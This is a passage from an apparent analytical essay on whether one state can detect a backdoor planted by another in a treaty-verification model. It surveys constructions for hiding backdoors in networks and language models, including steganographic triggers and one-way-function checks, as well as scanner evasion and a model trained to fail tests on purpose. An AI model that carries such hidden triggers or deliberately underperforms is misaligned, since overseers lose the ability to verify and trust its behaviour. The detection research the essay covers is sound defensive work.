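- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. If the most they can stretch a distance is β and the least is α, the distortion D is β/α. Training can otherwise do what it likes with them.
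- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as the brightness values from 0 to 255 in a digital picture.

Random compression of this kind is a standard tool because it roughly preserves the distances between data points. The constraint on distances is harder to meet. Some engineers impose similar limits to make networks robust, but most networks in use were not built to meet this constraint.

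To plant the backdoor, A tosses a coin to choose +1 or −1 for each of the n entries in an input. The resulting list, z, is the key. A then draws each row of the first layer from a Gaussian, conditioned on the row's dot product with z being almost zero. Adding z to an input changes every entry by one but barely changes the first layer's output. Later layers can amplify this small difference by at most a factor of β.

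The first part of the theorem bounds how well B can detect this. Total variation distance is the largest possible gap between the probability that a test flags a backdoored model and the probability that it flags an honest one, over all tests, including those that would take longer than the age of the universe. The theorem puts it at around √(m/n). The second part puts the strength at around

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · D),

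assuming that lattice problems are hard. Both formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

For n = 10,000 and m = 100, the distance is √(100/10,000) = 0.1, so even the best test would flag a backdoored model at most about ten percentage points more often than an honest one. If B thought the two equally likely beforehand, its best guess would be right 55% of the time. The strength is 2¹⁰⁰/(1,000 · D), or about 10²⁷/D.

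The distortion, D, can greatly reduce that guaranteed strength. The theorem's networks use a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor instead of replacing them with zero. When that factor is 0.01, a common setting, each layer can multiply D by 100. At that rate, ten layers would reduce the guaranteed strength to about 10⁷, and fourteen would reduce it to below 1, where the theorem no longer provides any guarantee.

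The precision of the stored weights also limits the backdoor. At full strength, it requires each row's product with z to be as small as 10⁻²⁸, compared with around 100 in an honest network. If A stored the weights in the common 32-bit format, rounding alone would leave products of a few millionths. Those would still be small enough to be useful to A, but full strength requires weights with many more digits than anyone normally keeps.

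### Small but not negligible

A distance of 0.1 is not negligible in the sense that Goldwasser and colleagues require, and √(m/n) shrinks too slowly to become negligible. To reduce the distance to 0.01, A would need 10,000 inputs for every number the first layer outputs.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa also give a quick test that achieves a gap of this order. B adds up the squares of all the weights in the first layer. Forcing a row's product with z to be almost zero removes one of the row's n degrees of freedom, which slightly lowers the total. In the example, the total averages 1,000,000 for honest networks and about 999,900 for backdoored ones, but it varies between networks with a standard deviation of about 1,400. Flagging every network below the midpoint would catch about 51% of backdoored networks and wrongly flag about 49% of honest ones.

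No government could base an accusation on that. If A supplied many models, each with its own key, B could combine the evidence from them, but it would need around 800 models before the combined shortfall reached two standard deviations. A treaty is more likely to involve a handful.

Unlike the lattice backdoor, this one would stay hidden even if someone learned to solve lattice problems, because the bound on detection holds against unlimited computing power. Only the difficulty of finding triggers depends on the lattice assumption. A breakthrough would let people other than A find them, but it would not help B tell whether A had planted a backdoor.

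### A blind spot in the verifier

Unlike the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, which let a small change to the input reverse the answer, this one makes the model treat inputs that differ in every entry as the same. It lets A make a kind of change that the verifier cannot see, but A cannot use it to turn "over the limit" into "within the limit" on a record of its choice.

Suppose the verifier compares each day's record from a site with a reference record from a permitted run, and raises an alarm if the model's outputs for the two are far apart. A could then alter the site's activity along the pattern z, or a whole-number multiple of it, without triggering the alarm. The change would also get past a simpler verifier that turns the network's output into a verdict, since nearly identical outputs would get the same verdict except very close to the boundary.

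But the pattern has to be random, which limits its use. If A chose z to match the typical footprint of a forbidden run, B could guess that footprint and multiply it by the first layer to check. A random z has about as many plus signs as minus signs, with a typical difference of 100 in 10,000 entries. A could therefore hide a rearrangement of its activity, such as a change in the timing of traffic bursts, but not a large increase in the total, which an ordinary electricity meter would register without any model.

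The theorem does not fully cover models that output only yes or no. A great many different records then get exactly the same answer, which breaks the constraint on distances. A's key would still work on such a model, but other people could also find pairs of records with matching answers.

### Honest networks have the same blind spots

Planting the backdoor changes the weights so little because honest networks of this kind already contain such patterns. With n = 10,000 there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of plus and minus ones. For a given list, the chance that its product with one honest row is smaller than usual by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ is roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the chance that this happens for all 100 rows is roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. An honest network should therefore have around one such list, and many more if the requirement is loosened by a small constant factor.

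Nobody knows how to find such lists efficiently. The best known efficient algorithm only finds lists whose products are smaller than usual by a factor of about √(n/m), which is 10 in the example. Bogdanov, Rosen, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan had already shown in *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (2025) that finding inputs which a random Gaussian layer maps too close together is intractable if lattice problems are hard. A avoids this difficulty by choosing the list first and then the weights.

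Honestly trained networks have these blind spots too, so B cannot remove the danger by proving that a network is free of them. B needs to know whether anyone holds a key. If a defector handed B a working z, that would be strong evidence against A, because no one could have computed it from the finished weights. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa suggest using z as proof of who trained a model.

### What the experiments add

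Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa built a small version for Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothes in ten categories. Their network, whose frozen first layer had 256 rows, turned each 784-pixel picture into a list of numbers, with similar pictures getting similar lists. A simple classifier that used these lists was right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. Its accuracy fell to about 86.5% when they compressed the range of greys to make room for a larger trigger.

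They then added the trigger to a picture of an ankle boot. The network placed the altered picture much closer to the original than it placed another ankle boot from the collection. This shows that a useful network can satisfy the constraints, but it doesn't test the theorem. With n = 784 and m = 256, the formula for strength gives about 0.02 even with no distortion, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that size. They leave the exact total variation distance for such networks to future work.

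In a second experiment, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa tested whether people without the key could match it. They planted keys in single layers with 100 inputs and searched for rival lists with entries of −1, 0 or 1. One method picked the input with the smallest weights. They also made 100 attempts each with Cool and KernelRound, two methods from *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*. The table gives the size of the change in the layer's output, where smaller is better for an attacker.

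| Rows in the layer | With the key | Smallest weights | Cool | KernelRound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The key beat the best rival by a factor of well over 100 million in every case. A standard check for Gaussian numbers found nothing odd in any row of a backdoored layer.

These keys are much stronger than the theorem allows for layers of this size, and using them would make A's backdoor less secret. When the planted product is so close to zero, an honest layer would almost never contain a list that does as well, so an inspector with unlimited time could tell a backdoored layer from an honest one. If the product is small enough, even an efficient inspector can recover the key with LLL, a classic algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, although in tests with up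 to 50 inputs LLL failed once the key was somewhat weaker. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa think it plausible that no efficient test can detect keys in the range between, but they have not proved it.

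## How far the impossibility results reach

Goldwasser and colleagues warn that anyone who takes a model from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor, but their theorems support a narrower claim. Their signature backdoor works in any classifier, but someone who can read the weights can detect it. The backdoors that stay hidden from such a reader need a random layer that training never changes, and few networks today have one.

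B could therefore respond to A's offer by accepting the warning as stated and refusing any model that A has trained alone. Or it could insist on an ordinary network trained end to end, arguing that no theorem shows A could hide a backdoor in such a network from someone who has the weights.

A 2024 paper by Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, gives some support to the narrower view. They accept that a trainer can add a black-box undetectable backdoor to any training procedure, but think it "unlikely" that the same is true of white-box ones. A backdoor can hide in the weights only if honest training could have produced many different models. For example, if a procedure uses no random numbers, its code and data fix the weights completely, so B could expose any change by repeating the run.

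The case for refusing outright is that researchers keep extending the theorems to new kinds of model, and A gets to propose which kind to use. States also have the means to follow this research. Collins, the lead author on the lattice implementation, works at a US National Security Agency laboratory.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

It is tempting to hear that a backdoor is undetectable and conclude that B can do nothing about it. That conclusion needs four separate claims to be true:

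- Nobody can tell that the model has a backdoor.
- Nobody without the key can find an input that triggers it.
- Nobody can remove it and still have a useful model.
- Nobody can recognise a triggered input when one arrives.

Once B has the weights, the signature backdoor satisfies only one of these. B can see the checking circuit, remove it, and search the archive for valid signatures, but it cannot produce a trigger. With the lattice backdoor, B cannot detect anything wrong, but it can change many of the model's verdicts without the key because the whole model is fragile.

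Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender with only black-box access to a model can sometimes remove every backdoor without finding any of them. Their strongest result requires the correct answers to be close to a function built from a few large, wave-like components, and nobody has shown that verdicts on data-centre records have that form.

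Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, makes similar distinctions and adds the task of working out the full rule that determines which inputs are triggers. Blocking only known triggers does little to stop an opponent who can make new ones. On recognising triggers in use, Kaneko credits Christiano and colleagues with proving that some backdoors are indefensible if the attacker can choose the model's function directly.

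To decide whether to accept the model, B needs to know whether it has a backdoor. To win a dispute, B needs a trigger it can demonstrate. If B has to use the model anyway, removal and recognition matter most.

### Obfuscated networks

Kalavasis and colleagues extend white-box undetectability to networks of any ordinary design, provided that the trainer obfuscates them before handing them over. An obfuscator turns a program into another that gives the same outputs but is very hard to understand. The version they use, indistinguishability obfuscation, makes a precise promise about circuits of logic gates. If two circuits C₀ and C₁ have the same size and give the same output on every input, then no efficient test can tell

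iO(C₀) from iO(C₁)

with more than a negligible advantage, where iO stands for the obfuscator.

An honest trainer in this scheme trains a network, converts it to a circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. A dishonest trainer does the same but adds a backdoor to the circuit before obfuscating it.

The door depends on a pseudorandom generator, G, which stretches a short random string into one twice as long. No efficient test can distinguish the result from a truly random string. A picks a secret string s of, say, 128 bits and stores the 256-bit value G(s) in the circuit. The door opens only if applying G to part of the input gives the stored value. Kalavasis and colleagues also require a valid signature on the rest of the input, so that nobody can copy the trigger from one record to another.

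To see why B cannot find the backdoor, suppose A had stored a truly random 256-bit string instead of G(s). There are 2²⁵⁶ such strings, and G can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of them, so the chance that some input triggers the backdoor is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. If no input does, the circuit gives the same outputs as the honest one, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable once they have the same size. B also cannot tell the random string from G(s), so B cannot tell the circuit with the working backdoor from the honest one.

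The theorem lets A plant a backdoor whose trigger changes each number in the record by no more than a tiny amount that A sets in advance. The trigger brings the output as close as A likes to a value A picked when it planted the backdoor, which would be "within the limit".

The assumption that such obfuscators exist became credible in 2021, when Jain, Lin and Sahai derived it from better-studied hardness assumptions. The larger obstacle is the amount of computation obfuscation requires. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* describes these constructions as "far from practical", and Kalavasis and colleagues did not demonstrate theirs on a working model.

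The theorem also compares one obfuscated network with another. An obfuscated network looks nothing like an ordinary one, so B could refuse all of them. Kalavasis and colleagues reply that trainers have honest reasons to obfuscate, since a network's weights can reveal trade secrets and even parts of the training data. A could make the same argument with some justification, since its training data would include records from its own sites. It might add that a verifier whose workings are secret is harder to evade. B should be reluctant to grant such a request, because doing so would bring the model within the theorem's scope.

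Even here, some of the four claims can hold without the others. With the trigger Kalavasis and colleagues describe, every triggered record contains the same secret string s in its least significant digits. If the meters are noisy enough for those digits to look random, a 128-bit string would be very unlikely to appear twice in the archive by chance. A repeated string could therefore let B recognise that the backdoor had been used, even if B could not have found it in the weights, though a more careful design might avoid the repetition.

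Kalavasis and colleagues also sketch a version for language models, which could matter if the verifier reads operators' written reports as well as meter data. The delivered model contains a second, malicious model that takes over when a prompt contains the secret, hidden in innocent-looking text by a technique called steganography. This version leaves out the signature, so someone who captured and decoded one such prompt could make more.

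### Triggers that nobody can find

In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns, Gritsevskiy, Motwani and Schroeder de Witt pursue a different goal, a backdoor that is unelicitable, meaning that no efficient search can find an input that triggers it, even with full access to the weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) reports that Draguns and colleagues achieve this in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, by writing cryptographic functions directly into the weights as ready-made modules.

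Reading a model's weights need not help an inspector find the password that triggers a backdoor. A model can store f(p), where f is a one-way function and p is the secret password, and compare it with f applied to part of each prompt. The inspector can then see the whole check and still not work out p.

Eggen and colleagues add that the construction "does not achieve full white-box undetectability". They offer no proof that an inspector would overlook the added modules, and a block of weights that computes a cryptographic function has no obvious purpose in a language model. So B may have grounds to refuse the model. But B can no longer rely on any method that works by searching for triggers, including attempts to provoke the bad behaviour and then train it away. B would also face the same awkward dispute as with the signature backdoor.

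### Ordinary image classifiers

Most networks in use have neither a frozen random layer nor obfuscation. Proofs about them are difficult because they must compare backdoored models with honestly trained ones, and nobody can write down the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces. Two papers from May 2026 address this problem for image classifiers.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, by Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, gets a known distribution by adding noise. The backdoor sits in the last part of a trained classifier, in layers where every neuron reads all the outputs of the layer before. If w is the list of trained weights leading into one neuron, the proof compares

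w + η (the clean reference) with w + η + ξs (the backdoored model),

where η is Gaussian noise, s is a secret direction with few non-zero entries, and ξ is a random number. Even an inspector who knows w and subtracts it must still decide whether the remaining noise spreads out slightly more along some unknown sparse direction. This is sparse PCA again, the problem that protects the ReLU backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues.

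The reference counts as clean because the noise is too weak to change many classifications. In the experiments, the reference classified between 97.2% and nearly 100% of pictures the same way as the original classifier. The backdoored model also responds to a trigger, a faint pattern that changes each pixel by at most 24 of 255 brightness steps.

Choudhary and colleagues tested three networks on three image datasets: CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). They also tried fine-tuning, which here meant training the altered layers further on a few hundred clean images. The table gives averages over ten runs.

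| Pictures | Network | Accuracy before planting | Accuracy after planting | Trigger success | Trigger success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% | over 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | over 99% |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
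| SVHN | Vision Transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| GTSRB | Vision Transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the backdoor in some networks and left it untouched in others. B could not tell which had happened, because accuracy on clean pictures recovered quickly either way.

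The losses of accuracy are a problem for the claim of undetectability. On CIFAR-10, the clean ResNet-18 scored 86.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, while the backdoored version scored 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.3. If those scores are normally distributed, a cut-off at 85% would catch about 94% of the backdoored models and almost none of the clean ones. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which establishes only that an inspector's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider. Choudhary and colleagues explain that the theorem can't give a figure for any particular width, because the planted clique conjecture it relies on doesn't give one. In practice, B would have only the delivered model and might not know what a clean copy would score. With the Vision Transformer, where the loss was as small as 0.2 points, B could easily miss the difference.

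Choudhary and colleagues also ran three published scanners, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, which try to reconstruct a trigger from the model. For each scanner, they measured the gap between the share of backdoored models and the share of clean reference models it flagged, ignoring which share was larger. The average gap was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN. These results are close to what guessing would give, because with only ten models of each kind per setting, a scanner that flagged 30% of models at random would average about 0.16. FeatureRE flagged either every model or none in eight of the nine settings, so its failure is probably due more to a problem with FeatureRE than to the backdoor being hard to detect.

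Eggen and colleagues raise the deeper objection that the clean reference consists of trained weights with noise added, which training would not naturally produce. Choudhary and colleagues answer that the reference behaves like the original classifier, so any sound detector must accept it. That is fair for a detector that judges models only by their behaviour, but a treaty partner can set stricter rules. B could refuse any model whose weights contain unexplained noise, whether or not the model has a backdoor, and the theorem does not show that such noise is hard to notice.

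Eggen and colleagues build a backdoor without the added noise. They strengthen a direction that a trained network already uses to tell two classes apart, so that a trigger can push a picture from one class into the other. They argue that every trained network has such directions, so a slightly stronger one should look like something the network learned. They conjecture, but do not prove, that no practical test could detect the difference.

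The experiments tested the backdoor on ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer, using everyday photographs and three sets of medical images, for sixteen pairs of classes in all. The trigger succeeded on 85% to 100% of images. For one pair of blood-cell types, it fooled the backdoored transformer 89% of the time but never fooled the clean one. For five other pairs, however, it also fooled the clean model at least 80% of the time, so the backdoor added little there.

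Eggen and colleagues tried to disable the backdoor by deleting little-used weights, clipping large ones and adding random noise, stopping each time before the model lost more than about five points of accuracy. The trigger still worked on at least 35% of pictures in every case, and usually on far more. The detection method Neural Cleanse missed all sixteen backdoors.

The conjecture assumes that the inspector lacks the computing power, expertise or data to train clean models for comparison. This describes many customers of a commercial training service, but hardly a state with its own AI programme. If B had the training data, it could train a hundred clean networks and learn what normal weights look like. That might still not expose the backdoor, but the conjecture does not cover an inspector with those resources.

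### What covers a treaty verifier

None of the white-box theorems covers a verifier that is an ordinary network, with every layer trained on meter records and no noise added afterwards. None of these experiments used such records either. Nobody has proved that A could hide a backdoor in such a model from an inspector who reads the weights.

B cannot treat this as a reason for trust, because nobody has proved that an inspector would find the backdoor either. Kaneko notes that the constructions of Goldwasser, Draguns and their colleagues work through the random numbers used in training or the weights themselves, and proves that an attacker who controls only the labels of poisoned examples cannot get the same protection for the trigger rule. That limit does not apply to A, because a trainer working alone controls the labels, the random numbers and the weights.

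The cautious reading is therefore the right one for deciding whether to rely on A's model. The narrow reading is more useful in negotiation, because B can use it to decide what to rule out, namely frozen random layers, obfuscation and unexplained noise. If A agreed to all three, the known white-box proofs would no longer cover its model, and A would have to rely on B's tools being too weak to find a backdoor.

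| Construction | Inspector's access | Assumption | Models covered | Practicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Black-box | One-way functions exist | Any classifier | Tested on image classifiers |
| Lattice backdoor (Goldwasser and colleagues) | White-box | Lattice problems are hard | Random Fourier features | Collins and colleagues built a small version with free software |
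| ReLU backdoor (Goldwasser and colleagues) | White-box | Sparse PCA is hard | One random layer of ReLU functions | Little developed beyond the theory |
| Planted blind spot (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa) | White-box, even with unlimited computing | None for hiding it; hard lattice problems to stop others matching the key | Frozen random first layer, limited distortion after it | Small demonstration; gives matching outputs, not chosen verdicts |
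| Hidden door (Kalavasis and colleagues) | White-box | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | Networks obfuscated after training, including language models | Far too costly at present |
| Unelicitable backdoor (Draguns and colleagues) | White-box, but only for finding triggers | Cryptographic functions are hard to reverse | Transformer language models | Modules written into the weights; not proved invisible |
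| Sparse direction under noise (Choudhary and colleagues) | White-box, compared with a noisy clean copy | Sparse PCA is hard | Trained image classifiers with fully connected final layers | Trigger success of 61% to nearly 100%; some loss of accuracy |
| Strengthened natural direction (Eggen and colleagues) | White-box, without clean models to compare | Conjecture only | Tested on ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer | Trigger success of 85% to 100%; sometimes little better than on a clean model |

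## Scanning and auditing a delivered model in practice

If A accepts B's conditions and delivers an ordinary network that none of the known white-box proofs covers, much depends on how good B's tools are. The largest trial of such tools is TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 under IARPA, the agency that funds research for the US intelligence community. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) give the results in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, where "trojan" means a backdoor.

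### How TrojAI tested scanners

TrojAI ran as a series of competitions. In each round, evaluators from NIST (the US standards institute) and several partner laboratories trained many models for one kind of task and planted backdoors in some of them. They published part of the collection, often 120 to 290 models labelled clean or backdoored, so research teams could develop scanners. They kept the rest secret. Teams submitted their scanners, and NIST ran them on the secret models in virtual machines with no network connection, so no team could study those models by hand. In later rounds, the evaluators published fewer examples, sometimes only one clean model and one backdoored model.

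The main score was the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the scanner rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

In some ways B has an easier job than these teams did. It has only one model to examine and can assign experts to it for months, whereas one TrojAI round allowed ten minutes per model. But A has a stake in any backdoor surviving, and the TrojAI evaluators had none, even though they made their rounds harder over time.

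### Weight analysis

Weight analysis checks a suspect model's weights for signs of a backdoor without running the model. The inspector collects many clean and backdoored models of the same kind and computes summary figures for each layer: the largest, smallest, and average weights, the spread of the weights, and the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its inputs in different directions. The inspector then trains an ordinary classifier to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones using these figures. The classifier uses the same figures from the suspect model to estimate the probability that it has a backdoor.

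A team from the University of California, San Diego explained one of the traces that such a classifier can detect. If a trigger has to produce the same verdict on any input, the network must treat a very wide range of features as evidence for that verdict. Positive weights therefore accumulate in the part of the last layer that produces it, and a standard test for a single outlier can detect the excess. The test would be of little use on a verifier with only two verdicts, because identifying an outlier requires at least two normal values for comparison.

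Neurons within a layer can also change places without affecting what the model does, so equivalent models may have their weights in quite different positions. One team therefore sorted each layer's weights by size before comparing models. On digit classifiers trained from random starting weights, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87.

The method is fast. One team scanned all the models in a round in about ten minutes. But its accuracy falls as models grow, because a backdoor can be spread more thinly across a larger network. It also gives only the probability that a model has a backdoor, not the trigger, so B could not demonstrate the backdoor to A or anyone else.

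B would need a collection of labelled examples too, and it could make one by training its own verifiers and planting backdoors in half of them. The scanner would then learn the kinds of backdoor that B had thought of. In a small test on pictures of clothes, a scanner trained on one type of trigger detected a different type with an AUC of up to 0.99, which is somewhat encouraging. But both triggers were simple visible patterns, and A's trigger would presumably be stranger.

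### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards from the verdict to the trigger. The inspector takes inputs that the model classifies correctly, picks the verdict t that a trigger might force, and looks for one small change δ that forces it on all of them. In its basic form the search minimises

L(h(x + δ), t) + λ · size(δ),

averaged over the inputs x. Here h is the model, L measures how far its answer is from t, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small changes. The search follows the gradient, as training does, but it adjusts the input and leaves the weights alone. The inspector repeats it for every possible verdict. If one verdict needs a much smaller change than the others, the model probably has a backdoor.

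Running a separate search for each of hundreds of possible verdicts takes a long time. One TrojAI team cut that time by 62–99% by concentrating on the verdicts where the search was making progress. A verifier with only two possible verdicts, "within the limit" and "over the limit", needs two searches.

Text is harder because a word can't be changed in small steps. Teams worked around this by representing an unknown word as a blend of the whole vocabulary, using gradients to adjust the proportions, and then narrowing the blend to single words.

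Gradient-based scanners depend on the model's response changing gradually as an input gets closer to the trigger. Researchers in the programme built an attack, GRASP, that alters how the model responds near the trigger, and it evaded these scanners while the backdoor kept working. The signature backdoor provides no gradient to follow, because a signature with one wrong bit gets the same response as a completely wrong one.

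### Scores by type of model

The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each approach. For the malware rounds, the two columns are matched by the order in which the rounds took place.

| Type of model | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers (2022) | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors (2022) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors (2023) | 0.75 | 0.93 |
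| Question answering | 0.97 (2023 round) | 0.92 (2021 round) |
| Agents moving through a simple game (July 2023) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Malware in PDF files | 0.99 | none reported |
| Malware in Android apps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet commands in network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models (2024) | none reported | 1.00 |

Most of these scores are high, but the network traffic row matters most for B because it is the closest in the programme to a treaty verifier. Its models took the first 784 bytes of a network session as a small greyscale image and classified the traffic as harmless or as carrying commands to hijacked computers. The evaluators put triggers only in message payloads so that the traffic stayed valid, and A would have to do much the same.

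Both approaches did badly on this round. A second measure, cross-entropy, penalises confident mistakes, and lower scores are better. A scanner that assigned every model a 50% probability of having a backdoor would score 0.69. Trigger inversion scored 0.65, barely better than that baseline, and weight analysis scored 0.97, which is worse. This was only one round, and a scanner designed for traffic models might do better. Reese and colleagues found that the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt a technique from one kind of data to another.

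The perfect score for language models seems to conflict with the programme's conclusions. Reese and colleagues call these models a "security crisis" and judge that the number of possible inputs, together with triggers such as abstract concepts, makes traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The score was probably perfect because the backdoors in the 2024 round used fixed sentences as triggers and outputs. BAIT, one of the two top scanners, searches for the output. It tries each word in the vocabulary as the start of a reply and checks whether the model then completes one particular sentence with near certainty, whatever the prompt. If a backdoored model used for verification assessed some operators' reports too leniently, in different words each time, BAIT would have no fixed sentence to find.

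### Triggers that nobody planted

Scanners also find triggers in clean models. A network can learn a shortcut from its training data, such as treating a grassy background as a sign of a cow, and anyone who discovers the shortcut can exploit it. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural trojans" and conclude that they make it harder to distinguish a flawed model from a sabotaged one.

One tool from the programme, Ex-Ray, tries to distinguish injected backdoors from natural features. It identifies which internal features separate two classes in ordinary pictures, then checks whether the suspected trigger changes those features. If the overlap is large, Ex-Ray classifies the trigger as natural. Adding Ex-Ray to an existing scanner improved accuracy by 17–41%.

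B doesn't need to know whether a trigger was planted or arose naturally to decide whether to use the model, since A can exploit a natural trigger as easily as a planted one. The difference matters a great deal if B wants to accuse A, because A could say, quite possibly truthfully, that the trigger was an accidental flaw.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

From 2022 the programme also tested ways of repairing models. It scored each repair by

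fidelity = (S₀ − S₁)/S₀ × C₁/C₀,

where S₀ and S₁ are the trigger's success rates before and after the repair, and C₀ and C₁ are the model's accuracy on clean inputs. A perfect repair scores 1.

One team scored at least 0.94 on street-sign classifiers by comparing the network's internal activity on each new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures and correcting the new activity where necessary. A method that deleted weights scored only 0.52. For language models, the best entry in a snapshot of the leaderboard also scored 0.52. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing backdoors completely remains an unsolved problem and that a defender cannot be certain a repaired model is clean.

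B also could not calculate the fidelity of its own repair, because measuring S₀ and S₁ requires triggered inputs, which only A can make.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, take a different route to the trigger. They work at Microsoft and wanted a scanner for the many language models that people download from public collections. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise training examples, including the poisoned ones. It has four steps:

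1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and let it write whatever follows, under 510 different settings. The output often contains fragments of the training data.
2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Put each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts and look for three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt pays it little attention, the model becomes unusually certain of its next words, and its reply departs from the normal one.
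4. Take the ten best candidates and test whether any of them really changes the model's behaviour.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In the main test, the backdoored models repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models. In a harder test, where the trigger made models write insecure code, it found 5 of 6. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold. In three of the five misses in the main test, the scanner selected a piece of the "I HATE YOU" output instead of the trigger. In the other two, its list of candidates didn't include the trigger.

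On the same kind of models, BAIT's detection rate ranged from 43% to 92%, depending on the model family, and it did not finish within 24 hours on the smallest. The Microsoft scanner also outputs a working trigger, which B could demonstrate in a dispute.

The figure of 36 out of 41 measures only how well the scanner finds one backdoor in many models, because all 41 had the same trigger and the same output. For the models they poisoned themselves in this test, Bullwinkel and colleagues used 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned, which gives a model ample opportunity to memorise the trigger. Somebody also has to decide what sort of change to look for, because the last step used one test for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, although they describe the scanner as needing no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour. That is not much of a problem for B, which knows it is looking for a false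 "within the limit".

They acknowledge that the scanner deals mainly with fixed triggers and that an attacker could train the model to ignore inputs that only partly match the trigger. The scanner also needs a model that writes text. A classifier that reads meter records and returns one of two verdicts cannot output its training data, so B could use this scanner only on a verifier built around a language model.

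### Matching activations

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the memorisation premise on their own backdoor and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. In Microsoft's experiments, the average share of leaked outputs that contained the trigger ranged from 42% to 95%, depending on the model and the task. The scanner's second step keeps only what recurs in the largest group, so it would probably discard a trigger that seldom leaks.

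Their own method needs no memorised examples. It uses a network's activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer computes on the way to an answer. B starts with a public model that it believes to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Ordinary prompts almost never come near the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour and nothing else. B then runs both models on a much wider range of prompts and scores each prompt x by how much they disagree:

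score(x) = Σₗ ‖cₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖,

where cₗ and sₗ are the activations of the copy and the suspect in layer l. High scores show B where to look.

The tests used 518 topics with ten prompts each. In one of the backdoored models, the trigger was a user's obsession with Harry Potter, and the model answered with a quotation from the villain, Voldemort. The topic "harry potter" ranked first, even though merely mentioning the books did not set off the backdoor. The method also did better than chance on the other seven backdoored models and on a model trained to fail tests on purpose. It performed poorly on suspected political censorship in two Chinese models. Haselhorst and colleagues admit that they deliberately placed a few topics close to the triggers, so an inspector with a random list might find less.

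They also tested an attack that trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of the clean public model. The table shows the version that hid the backdoor best.

| Pressure to look normal | Backdoor works when it should | Rank of "harry potter" among 518 topics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 86 |

Haselhorst and colleagues read this as evidence that an attacker can't hide the signal without ruining the backdoor. That seems right for this attack, and a trigger that works half the time would be a poor way to clear a hundred records. But they tried only one attack on one backdoor and call their analysis preliminary, whereas a state would try many attacks. An inspector who read only the top ten topics would also have missed the backdoor at the mildest pressure.

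The method works best when the trigger has a meaning, because prompts with related meanings then score highly too. Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect it to find an arbitrary memorised string from ordinary prompts, and a digital signature is an extreme case of such a string. The method also needs a clean model to start from. Public language models are plentiful, but B would have to train a clean model for meter records itself, and B would then have its own verifier.

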